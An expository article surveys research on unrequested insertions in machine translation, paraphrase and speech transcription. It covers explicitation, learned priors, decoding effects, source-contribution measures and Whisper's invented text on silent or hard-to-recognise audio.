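# What language models add when asked only to translate, paraphrase or transcribe, and what it shows about them

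## Faithful transformation and what counts as an insertion

People often use language models to translate, reword or correct texts and to transcribe recordings. The user wants the same content in another form, but the model sometimes adds to it. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example from their work at the translation company Language Weaver. An English sentence describes the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a grave threat to global peace. The Dutch translation attributes the program to North Korea ("van Noord-Korea"), although the English sentence names no country.

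The addition has several possible explanations, and it would be evidence of something different under each. The model may have learned from years of news which countries' missile programmes tend to make headlines. UN Geneva's *DPR Korea ploughing ahead with nuclear and ballistic missile programme* (2025) is the sort of page that puts almost the same phrase next to that country's name. The original document may instead have mentioned North Korea a line earlier, and the model only carried the name forward. Vasileva and Sim print the sentence without its context and don't name the model. The model might also have a broader tendency to name culprits, or the addition might be a slip that a second run would not repeat.

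A behavioural probe is a task that researchers set to learn about a model from what it does. The more familiar probes are open-ended prompts that leave the content to the model, such as requests to write a story, give an opinion or describe itself. An addition to a translation is appealing as evidence by comparison, because nobody asked for it and the source shows what should have been there. Whether it is good evidence of what a model expects or tends to do, or better evidence than the answer to an open-ended prompt, depends first on what counts as an addition.

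### How tightly the source binds the output

In a faithful-transformation task, the output should keep the content of a given source. These tasks vary widely in how much freedom they give the model.

Verbatim transcription leaves the least room for change. Every word in the transcript should match a word that somebody spoke, and anyone with the recording can check. Translation replaces all the words, so a word-by-word check is impossible, but the content should stay the same. Paraphrase leaves more room than translation, even though it stays within one language. The writer could have kept the original wording, so every change is a choice, and synonyms seldom match exactly. The linguist Roman Jakobson's *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* treats rewording as a kind of translation and points out that every celibate is a bachelor but not every bachelor is a celibate.

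When a model copy-edits a text, it is hard to say which new words go beyond the request, because the user has asked for an improvement, and that might reasonably include a smoother transition or a firmer claim. This is true even though copy-editing keeps most of the original words and so looks stricter than paraphrase. Summary is looser still, because the model has to drop most of the source and state its overall point in new words.

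The less freedom a task allows, the stronger the case that an extra phrase came from the model and not from the task. Transcription gives a model no reason to add a sentence, while editing a cover letter gives it several reasons to add an adjective.

### Insertions, and things that resemble them

An insertion is content in the output that the source does not support and the user did not request. Both halves of that definition matter, and the second is easy to forget. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, ran twelve open-weight models on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs and counted how often the output contained explanatory text or text in the wrong language. When the prompt simply asked for a translation, Google's Gemma 3 27B did this in 99.73% of cases. When the prompt added that the model should "only output the target text", the rate fell to 3.24%. For Meta's small Llama 3.2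 3B the fall was from 69.54% to 7.09%. (Nine of the twelve models ended up between 3% and 4.2% under the stricter wording. The count relies partly on keyword matching, so some of what remains may be false alarms.)

Someone who types only "translate this" might well welcome a note on the grammar. So if a model stops adding such text once the user rules it out, the additions are weak evidence of anything beyond how the model handles a loose request. Additions inside the translation matter more, because a reader would take them for the source author's words.

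Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed how researchers classify errors of meaning in generated text and found almost complete agreement on the top-level categories, which are leaving content out, adding content, and replacing the right content with the wrong content. Replacement, which in translation is called mistranslation, is the easiest to confuse with insertion. WMT's *Critical error categories and examples*, a guide from the main yearly conference on machine translation, gives the example of "You're a band of brothers" translated as "You're a band of bastards". The translation contains an insult that the source does not, but it is a mistranslation rather than an insertion because the system was translating a word that was there, "brothers", and got it wrong.

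*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's translation model for some 200 languages, uses "added toxicity" for offensive words in a translation whose source has none. The term covers both mistranslated words and words with no counterpart in the source. Grouping them makes sense for protecting users, who see the insult either way, but it makes less sense for learning about the model. A misread noun is enough to explain an offensive mistranslation, while a slur with no counterpart in the source needs some other explanation.

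Softening means replacing or removing source content so that the output is milder than the source, as when "liar" becomes "mistaken". It can happen through omission or mistranslation, but it differs from both because the change is always toward milder text, and a consistent direction may be worth explaining.

The North Korea sentence is close to one of these borders. Where the English has "its", the Dutch has "het" ("the") before the noun and the owner's name after it. Vasileva and Sim count the name as an addition. That seems right, because the word "its" alone doesn't identify a country, though one could also say that the model swapped a pronoun for a name.

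### Additions that the language forces

Translators sometimes have to add information because the target language requires it. Jakobson held that any language can express anything, if necessary by a roundabout phrase, and that languages differ in what they must convey. His example is "I hired a worker". To translate this into Russian, one has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, since Russian makes the speaker choose between a masculine and a feminine noun, and whether the hiring was completed, since the verb shows it. An English speaker might consider both questions irrelevant.

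English grammar sometimes requires a translator to add information that the source doesn't give. In the French "Il prit son chapeau", the word "son" agrees with the hat and doesn't indicate the sex of its owner, but the translator has to write either "He took his hat" or "He took her hat". Gumul (2017), in *Explicitation in Simultaneous Interpreting*, takes this example from the older literature on translation.

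An addition of this sort is an obligatory insertion. An insertion is optional if the output would still be correct without it. Gumul quotes a very similar test from the translation scholar Séguinot, who counts an addition as explicitation only if the translator could have written something vaguer that was still correct. "North Korea's" is optional by this test because Dutch has words for "its".

The term "obligatory" can be slightly misleading, because the grammar forces translators to make a choice but doesn't determine what they choose. Polish has one word for a brother's son and another for a sister's son, but no general word for a nephew. When a Polish magazine translated a *Guardian* column that mentioned "my nephew Edward", the translator made him a brother's son. Gumul uses this example to show that the translator had to be more specific than the English, but the choice was also a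 guess unless the translator knew the family. Translators can usually avoid guessing, but the result tends to be clumsy. Jakobson suggested "She has either two or more than two brothers" as a way to translate "She has brothers" into a language that distinguishes two from more than two.

An obligatory insertion cannot show that a model tends to bring up gender, because the model had to supply one. But its choices across many sentences that give no clue might still show which gender it treats as more likely. When an insertion is optional, we can try to explain both why the model added something and why it added that particular content.

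### From endless repetition to a single word

Vasileva and Sim classify additions in machine translation by how detached the output is from the source. They prefer the term "overgeneration" to the usual "hallucination" because some of the additions they found are harmless or even useful.

The oscillatory type, in which the system repeats itself without end, is at one extreme. One example is a repeated "aspetta", Italian for "wait". Older translation systems were prone to this. It shows that generation has broken down and probably not much else.

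A detached addition may be fluent, but all or nearly all of its content is missing from the source. The scheme includes refusals to translate in this category, along with the answer of a model that was given the fraction "1/3" to translate into Japanese and explained that a numerical fraction needs no translation. A partially detached addition contains a real translation plus unrelated text, typically an opening such as "Certainly!" or "Translation into Italian:".

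Vasileva and Sim added the minimally detached type to the scheme, and they put the North Korea example in it. A translation of this type is fluent and largely correct, and adds only a word or two that fit but are not in the source. In 2023, language models translating into Italian made a view of the sea "breathtaking" ("mozzafiato") and a large colour screen large "and bright" ("e luminoso"). A demand that began "At least give us an option" began with "Please" in the translation.

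All three additions make the text a little nicer. The "please" also replaced the grumpy "at least", so it is arguably softening as much as insertion. But the examples come from a short list that Vasileva and Sim printed because the additions were too short for their detection software to catch, which is unrelated to their tone. Their whole collection for this type has 22 additions in 197 English–Italian segments, which shows that such additions occur but is too small to show whether they usually make the text nicer.

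Small additions are the hardest to find and probably the most interesting for learning about a model. If an added word fits its context so well that a reader would not notice it, something led the model to assign it a high probability.

### Translators do it too

Human translators also add things, often on purpose, and translation scholars have studied this habit as "explicitation" since the 1950s. Vinay and Darbelnet defined it in 1958 as stating outright what the source leaves implicit because the context or situation makes it clear. In 1986 Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed that explicitation happens in translation generally, making translations more explicit, longer and more redundant than their sources (summarised in Bakti 2025, *The development of interpreting competence*).

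The linguist Kinga Klaudy later divided explicitation into four types, and the distinction between obligatory and optional explicitation comes from her scheme. In Bakti's account, a sentence is ungrammatical without an obligatory explicitation but not without an optional one. Pragmatic explicitation supplies knowledge that readers of the translation lack. Translation-inherent explicitation results from the process of translating itself.

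The pragmatic type comes closest to the Dutch sentence. In *PETra*, Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of an English text that mentions Angela Merkel, where a translator into Arabic might add that she is a former German chancellor. They collected 3,000 real sentence pairs with additions of this kind from TED talks and the European Parliament. In these pairs, "Tucson" becomes "Tucson (Arizona)", "5 degrees" becomes "5 degrees Celsius", and one talk's translation gives the name of the person meant by "him" in brackets.

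Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, looked for background information added in the English counterparts of French, Polish and Spanish Wikipedia sentences, and asked translators to judge the candidates. The most common addition was nationality. For example, where the Spanish has "Felipe II", the English has "Philip II of Spain". The study confirmed such additions, called explicitation, in only 0.2% to 0.4% of the sentence pairs. This figure is rough because nobody can be sure which Wikipedia sentences are translations. A model that added nationalities to one sentence in ten would add them far more often than human translators do.

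Models also produce good explicitations. Vasileva and Sim found two that they regard as good behaviour. One expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and the other rendered "Al's was around the corner" with the Italian for "Al's shop". A sensible criterion for telling these from the missiles example comes from the translation scholar Krüger, as reported by Gumul: an explicitation states something that was implicit in the source, and anything else is an addition. "NSW" does mean New South Wales, but whether "its" meant North Korea's depends on the rest of the document. If the text was about North Korea, the model did what the TED translator did with "him". If it was about Iran, the model attributed a false accusation to someone who never made it. Bakti cites a warning from the researcher Edina Robin about human translators that also applies here, that optional explicitation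 can slide into detail based on the translator's own interpretation.

### Where the extra words come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the instruction, the source and the text it has already written to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it and repeats the step. This procedure does not mark which words convey the source and which do not. Researchers can only estimate afterwards how much the source, rather than the text already generated, determined a given word. This estimate is called the source contribution.

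The Dutch sentence shows how an addition might arise in this way. Once the model had written "het" instead of a word for "its", the sentence no longer indicated whose programme it was. After "raketprogramma" ("missile programme"), the model could still have continued faithfully with the verb. But "van" ("of") is also a very natural word at that point, and a country's name is almost inevitable after it. This is a reconstruction, since Vasileva and Sim do not report the probabilities, but it suggests that a politically loaded phrase can follow from one minor choice a few words earlier.

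The source text and a model's habits can favour different wordings. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) used film subtitles to compare the probabilities that smaller language models gave to a stiff, literal Swedish translation and to an idiomatic one. The models favoured the idiomatic version less often when the English source was present. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) examined 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels and found that those more closely resembling original writing tended to score lower for faithfulness. This held for human translators and Google Translate, but only weakly for Google's newer TranslateGemma. Both resemblance and faithfulness were scored automatically, so the finding is only suggestive.

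Models acquire their habits in two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and an association between missiles and North Korea would come from this stage. The second, post-training, includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with suitable answers, and learning from human preferences, which makes the answers that people rated higher more probable. Some insertions look like products of post-training. One output that Qian and Scherrer collected had the statement "I am an AI assistant designed to be helpful" in place of a translation, and ordinary translated documents do not contain sentences like that.

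An insertion might reveal a learned prior or a disposition. A learned prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible content before, or in the absence of, evidence from the source. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts and settings. A model can have a strong prior that an unnamed nuclear and missile programme is North Korea's without having a disposition to name countries that the source leaves out. The prior would then show only when something else, such as that stray "van", created a place for a country's name.

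The prior and the disposition also require different evidence. To test for the prior, a researcher could use minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one feature, and see whether the country changes or disappears when "nuclear and ballistic missile program" is replaced with, say, "space program". To show the disposition, the same model would have to keep adding unrequested names with other subjects, in other languages and in tasks other than translation.

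## The argument from an insertion to a learned prior

Getting from "van Noord-Korea" to a claim about what the model has learned takes five steps:

1. The source does not supply the added content.
2. The instruction does not ask for it.
3. Therefore the model supplied it.
4. What a model regularly supplies in this way reflects what it learned in training.
5. What it learned there shows in other tasks too.

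Anyone with the full prompt can usually check whether the source or the instruction supplied the content. The claims about training and about other tasks are generalisations, so they require evidence from many outputs and some account of how a model's probabilities turn into the words a reader sees.

### Does the source really leave it out?

A source can contain information beyond its words. The written sentence "I have become a student" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but Italian requires either "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine) for "become". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found that systems translating such sentences directly from recordings often took the gender from the sound of the voice. Someone who compared the Italian with a written transcript would call "diventata" a guess, although the recording contained a cue.

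Earlier sentences in a document can do the same. The best reply is to control the source. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" or "she" with "they" in a standard set of test sentences, producing sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". If the developer is still a man in the Italian translation, the pronoun can't be the reason. A reader could take "they" to mean both people, so the control is imperfect, but it is much better than judging by eye whether a source indicates gender.

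### What does "translate" ask for?

Explicitations, such as "New South Wales" for "NSW", explain fewer apparent additions than one might expect. This weakens the objection that a request to translate is a request for a good translation, which would include explicitations. Vasileva and Sim's software flagged 59 English–Italian segments in which the annotators had not marked an addition, and only three of these were strictly explicitation. The rest came from errors in matching words across the two languages or from ordinary differences of phrasing. In one, the software flagged "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal") because it failed to match the phrase to the English "get".

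A stricter instruction also removes many additions, as it did for the explanatory notes that Qian and Scherrer counted. The rest of the objection changes what we can infer from an insertion, but we can still infer that the model learned something. If a model adds a country's name because human translators often do, it learned the habit from their work. The insertion would then be evidence of a convention in translation, and much weaker evidence of an association between missiles and North Korea.

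### Did the content come from the model?

A prompt often contains more than a source and an instruction. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave models five sample translations before the sentence to translate, a common way to improve results. In one case Tower, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2, returned an exact copy of the translation from the first sample. The output would look invented to a reader who hadn't seen the full prompt.

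An earlier conversation or a hidden system prompt could have the same effect, so a screenshot of a surprising translation is poor evidence. Translating the source text again in an empty conversation is an easy way to check.

### Prior odds and cues

Suppose the content did come from the model. Whether it reflects a learned prior depends on how the prior and the source combine, and a standard rule of probability describes this:

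odds after seeing the source = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the cue

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a cue favours one reading over another. If a cue is four times as likely to appear in sentences about women as in sentences about men, its ratio is 4 in favour of the feminine reading.

A model might have a 70% masculine prior for "the analyst", or odds of 7 to 3. If the sentence has no gender cue, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. A feminine cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies the feminine side of the odds by four, making them 7 to 12, so the masculine probability falls to 7/19, or about 37%. With a 95% prior, the same cue would leave the masculine probability at about 83%.

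A masculine form that contradicts a feminine cue can result from a strong prior or from weak use of the cue. Sentences without a gender cue isolate the prior, and minimal pairs show whether the model uses the cue. In Manna and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 gave the right gender in 48.9% of sentences but got both the "he" and "she" versions right in only 13.1% of pairs, so many of its correct answers probably depended little on the pronoun.

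In an example with both quantities, Conti and colleagues estimated the prior by replacing the processed recording with zeros, so that the part of the system that writes Italian had to work without it. For "become" in one sentence, the masculine form then had a probability of 85%. With the recording restored, the feminine form had a probability of 99%, so the strong prior made almost no difference. The odds changed from 17:3 in favor of the masculine to 99:1 in favor of the feminine, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 560.

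Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, point out that translation models compute the probabilities of a translation directly from the source. The models do not start with probabilities for target sentences and then update them on the source, so one might doubt that they have a prior at all.

The equation therefore describes a model's outputs, not its inner workings. We can always calculate a ratio from a probability with the cue and one without it. The ratio becomes informative if it predicts something else, for instance if the same cue shifts the odds by a similar factor for other professions. "The prior" also depends on how the researcher removes the cue. Replacing "she" with "they" and blanking out a recording are different interventions and may give different numbers.

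### How decoding changes the count

The output also depends on decoding, the step in which software uses the probabilities to pick the words. The software can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always pick the most likely word. Many translation systems have used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable complete one it finds.

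A setting called temperature covers the range between sampling and always taking the likeliest word. With two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. For the analyst in the example, masculine forms would appear at these rates:

| How the software picks | No cue | Feminine cue (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 37% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 25% |
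| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Under the last method, a prior of 51% and a prior of 99% both produce masculine forms every time. If a study covers many professions, the rate it finds is the share of professions for which the masculine is more probable, even if only slightly. An insertion rate can therefore greatly exaggerate a prior.

The method used to choose words from a model's probabilities can also hide a learned prior. If a model gives "breathtaking" a 10% chance after "view" and another word a higher chance, software that always picks the likeliest word will never add "breathtaking" there.

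Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in German–English translation. The recall of "she", meaning the share of its instances in the human translations that the system also produced, was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they stopped training the beam-search model early so that both systems would have the same overall quality score.

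But in fully trained models, lower temperatures and beam search again favoured the more common pronoun. In translations into English this was the masculine pronoun, while in translations into German it was "sie", which means "she" but also "they" and "you".

For whole sentences, the most likely output can be even less representative. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and word frequency, and more closely than beam search outputs did. Even on text similar to the training data, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered on average only 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair.

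When so many translations share the probability, the likeliest one may have very little of it. Earlier researchers had found that the likeliest translation was often an empty string, yet empty strings seldom turned up in Eikema and Aziz's samples. Eikema and Aziz argue that we should judge a model by its whole distribution. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees, although it focuses more on why the likeliest outputs can be bad than on how little probability they have. Eikema and Aziz studied small translation systems, and a 2026 chat model may concentrate its probability on far fewer outputs.

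The most informative measurement of an insertion is its probability, if the researcher measures it at the right point in the sentence. Italian articles usually show gender, so a feminine noun is almost certain after "la", and the useful comparison is between the probabilities of "la" and "il" one step earlier. For the Dutch sentence, the researcher would multiply the probability of "van" by the probability of "Noord-Korea" after it.

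When a company does not release these probabilities, repeated samples at temperature 1 are a good substitute. A single sample shows little more than that the word was possible, but a hundred samples would estimate a 70% prior to within about nine percentage points.

### How much of a word comes from the source

Researchers estimate source contribution in several ways. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) starts from the score of the word that the model rates highest and divides it among the parts of the network that fed into it, layer by layer, back to the input words. The total stays constant, so the input words' shares add up to 1. The source contribution is the sum of the source words' shares, and the rest belongs to the prefix, the part of the translation already written. The first word has a source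 contribution of 1 because it has no prefix.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) use a different calculation, ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. Within a layer, each output is a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one from each input. An input gets a larger share the closer its vector is to the sum. Combining these shares across all layers gives the contributions of the source and the prefix to each word.

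*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) describes a simpler method, which is to add random noise to the source and measure how much the probability of the next word varies. If it hardly varies, the word did not depend much on the source.

Voita and colleagues found that source contribution falls over the course of a translation, as the prefix gets longer and narrows down what can follow. When they gave a model the opening of an unrelated sentence as its prefix, source contribution dropped sharply at every later position, even when the opening was a single token.

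This helps explain how a translation can turn into fluent text about something else. If the source loses its influence, the model predicts each word only from the words so far, as a language model does when it writes free text. Each new word then joins the prefix and can take the translation further from the source. Insertions in this state are about as close as a translation gets to a sample from the prior, although that prior is always conditioned on the preceding words.

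How easily a model drifts depends partly on its training. In ordinary training, a translation model only continues correct human translations, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. When Voita and colleagues used a method that also trains on the model's own outputs, source contribution stayed higher after an unrelated opening. Source contribution also rose with the amount of training data. A high rate of detached translations may therefore reflect the training method or a shortage of data, and it doesn't show what the model's prior makes likely.

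Small insertions are harder to identify with this measure. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used ALTI+ to study the causes of added slurs, and treated a word with a source contribution below 40% as much more likely to be a hallucination. But the average for all words in the paper's translations was 39.0%, so many ordinary words must fall below that threshold. Some words naturally depend on the one before, as "for" relied on "thanks" in a Spanish–English translation that Ferrando and colleagues analysed.

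Results for language models are mixed. Zaranis and colleagues tested whether low source contribution could identify translations that were completely detached from the source. When one detached and one normal translation by Tower are picked at random, the detached one has the lower source contribution about 97% of the time for German–English and 89% for English–Russian. For Llama 2 the figure was 52%, barely above chance. Tower's detached translations were mostly copies of the samples in the prompt, and Llama 2's were not. The measure seems good at detecting that kind of copying, which is a very different task from detecting an extra adjective.

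High source contribution wouldn't rule out a learned association either. The words "nuclear and ballistic missile program" may be what makes "Noord-Korea" likely, in which case the source contributed a lot to a name it doesn't contain. ALTI+ also leaves out the final calculation that gives each word in the vocabulary its probability, so it can't show why a model wrote "he" instead of "she".

### Training frequency, learned prior and disposition

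An insertion that survives these checks might support a claim about the training data, the model's prior or its disposition. These claims are progressively stronger, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about training data sounds the most modest, but outputs alone can't establish it. Conti and colleagues chose systems with public training data so that they could count. Masculine forms made up 68% to 72% of the relevant words on average. Without the recording, a system of the type known as a Transformer gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language. Systems of another type, called Conformers, learned from the same collection of data and gave them only 63% to 64%. So nearly the same frequency went with one prior above it and another below it. (A blanked-out recording is an artificial input, so these priors are estimates.)

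The Conformers had a weaker masculine prior than the Transformer, but they chose the correct form for feminine terms only 39% to 50% of the time, compared with 77% to 81% for the Transformer. They relied more on their prior and less on the voice. Someone who counted only the wrongly masculine translations would probably have concluded that the Conformers had the stronger prior.

Post-training can change a prior too. Manna and colleagues found that Tower's masculine share on neutral sentences fell from 86% before instruction tuning to 75% after it. The model still learned its prior from data, since the tuning examples are training data, but its outputs no longer reflect the pretraining text alone.

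A claim about a learned prior needs evidence from neutral sources in several wordings, with probabilities or repeated samples for each, and minimal pairs to show that the supposed cue affects the output. Researchers can gather this evidence without access to the training data. The result describes the model in that kind of task.

The step from an insertion to a disposition is the least secure part of the argument. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) provide some relevant evidence in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They repeatedly turned answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 into new questions to estimate its prior about how strongly proteins switch genes on or off. They then tested whether this prior predicted GPT-4's answers to further questions better than a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely.

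The estimated prior predicted GPT-4's answers to the further questions only slightly better than the flat one. The correlation with GPT-4's answers was 0.86 with the estimated prior and 0.85 with the flat one for proteins that switch genes on, and 0.79 and 0.72 for proteins that switch genes off, although in the second case the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The further questions were also about proteins and genes and differed mainly in the number of cases, so the prior was tested only on similar questions.

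A prior inferred from translations would also have to affect the model's output in other tasks. A model could favour the masculine whenever an Italian article forces a choice, yet write stories with as many women as men, perhaps because its post-training included many stories and few sentences about analysts. To test whether the prior carries over, researchers should state their prediction before running the other tasks. For example, if a model adds "breathtaking" to a sea view because it tends to praise whatever it describes, it should also add compliments when it paraphrases a hotel listing, corrects the spelling of one, or translates a description of a car park.

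## Sentences transcribed from silence

When a model adds words to a transcript, it can be hard to show that nothing in the recording prompted them. Using a recording without speech removes most of that difficulty. The correct transcript of a humming refrigerator is empty, so any words in the output come from the model and can't be misheard speech.

Most of the evidence comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. It is old for an AI model but still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times those of the nearest open rival.

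### How Whisper learned to write over silence

Whisper processes sound 30 seconds at a time. It first turns the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy there is at each pitch over time. One half of the network, the encoder, converts the spectrogram into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, uses those numbers and the text so far to write the transcript token by token. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" in the paper that introduced Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. If a segment contains no speech, the decoder is supposed to produce a special marker, so the same component both detects whether there is speech and transcribes it.

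OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with whatever transcripts came with it. The team inspected the data, found a large number of transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, and filtered out many bad ones. The training set also included some segments without speech.

Early versions of Whisper tended to add the speaker's name to a transcript, and the name was nearly always wrong. Whisper had learned to add names because many of its training transcripts included them, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is speaking. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts that didn't name the speaker.

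Subtitle credits have lasted longer. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples from a discussion among Whisper's users. Whisper writes "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" when the audio is completely silent and the language is set to Arabic. In German it credits the subtitles to the broadcaster ZDF, and in Romanian it writes a reminder to like and subscribe. One user suggests that this happens because subtitlers often put their credit at the end of a video, where the sound is music, applause or nothing. A model trained on such videos would learn to associate silence with credits.

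OpenAI has not published the training data, and Radford and colleagues don't name the websites it came from, so this explanation is an inference. But it is a very good one, because people don't normally read subtitle credits aloud, and a model could hardly have learned them from accurate transcripts of speech.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. They took everyday sounds from four public collections, left out anything tagged as voice or music, and added files of noise and pure silence. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. Only 1,270 of the 41,231 different outputs occurred more than once, but those made up 67% of the cases where Whisper produced text, and two phrases alone made up about 35%.

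| Output | Share of invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| Thank you | 24.76% |
| Thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| So | 3.80% |
| Thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| Oh my god | 0.69% |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% |
| Meow | 0.48% |
| Subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% |

("Meow" may be an exception to the rule that every word comes from the model, since it is a reasonable caption for a recording of a cat.)

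The length of a recording strongly affected how often Whisper invented text. Barański and colleagues took 200 of the sounds and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. These 200 sounds were already unusually likely to produce text, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. The same sound also tended to produce different text at different lengths, and fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched Whisper's transcript of the original recording.

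Even a silent recording gives Whisper some information about what text to produce, because some texts accompanied silence far more often than others in the training data. The recording's length may also provide information in this way. "Thanks for watching" is therefore evidence of the text Whisper associates with silence, which may differ from what it would predict people say in general.

The rates also depend on the software around the model. Barański and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely word, so the 24.76% for "Thank you" is the phrase's share of the invented transcripts, not its probability. In another test, they added noises to correctly transcribed speech and varied the number of candidate transcripts the software kept. With one candidate, they detected inventions in 19.5% of files, and about a quarter of those contained a phrase from their list of common inventions.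 With five, the figures were 28.2% and about half. Beam search showed the same bias toward common outputs in translation.

Zolkepli found much higher rates for the same model. Large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 everyday sounds and for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, the background noise of a quiet room. If a lone full stop counts as output, both figures rise to 100%. Whisper's usual software discards a transcript when the model gives the no-speech marker a high enough probability. Differences in such safeguards probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

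Whisper can behave in a similar way when there is speech that it can't recognize. In the GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models*, the first large version of Whisper transcribed a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast in Amharic. From about ten minutes in until nearly the half-hour mark, it wrote little except English requests to subscribe to a channel. Even for large-v3, Zolkepli measured almost two errors per character in Amharic, so the speech may be little more informative to the model than noise.

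### Inventions in recorded interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study that made these inventions widely known, used recordings of ordinary speech from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's transcription service in April and May 2023.

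To find invented text, Koenecke and colleagues transcribed each segment twice, looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the true text, and checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The two rounds of transcription produced 312 transcripts with invented content, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful.

The largest harmful group, at 19% of the 312, contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes. After a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added several more in which he "killed a number of people". Another 13% contained false names, relationships or medical conditions. A further 8% imitated a presenter or pointed to a website. For example, a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince ended in "Thank you for watching!" *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other,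 experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reports that Whisper also added "which were Black" to a mention of "two other girls and one lady", and made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

The method could detect invented text only if it changed from one run to the next. If Whisper wrote the same "Thank you for watching" both times, the segment didn't count. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their total too low. It probably also undercounts stock phrases in particular, making violent or strange text look more typical than it was.

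Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% in the control group. Koenecke and colleagues attribute this difference partly to pauses, since 41% of the duration of the aphasia recordings contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Their statistical model supports this, but the effect is modest. Increasing the share without a detectable voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the estimated odds of invented text by about 1.3, while ten additional spoken words multiply them by about 1.75.

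A speaker's accent can also affect how many words a recogniser adds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, counted the words that nine recognisers added to English sentences people had read aloud. Whisper large-v3 added 9.62 words for every 100 spoken by people with an Indian accent, compared with 0.96 for people with a US accent. Most of the additions were repeated phrases or small function words, but about 9% changed the meaning, as when "Grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

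The 1% figure is now out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated the service. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favours the competitors, though, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed.

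Invented sentences also can't be identified once the recording is gone. Burke and Schellmann report that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a medical tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla deletes the recordings, so nobody can check an odd sentence in a patient's notes against what the patient said.

### Teaching Whisper to stay silent

A good way to avoid these sentences is to remove silence from the recording before Whisper receives it. In one test by Barański and colleagues, a separate speech detector reduced the rate of detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. But the detector only keeps blank audio from reaching the model. Zolkepli argues that the tendency to invent sentences is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tried to change it there.

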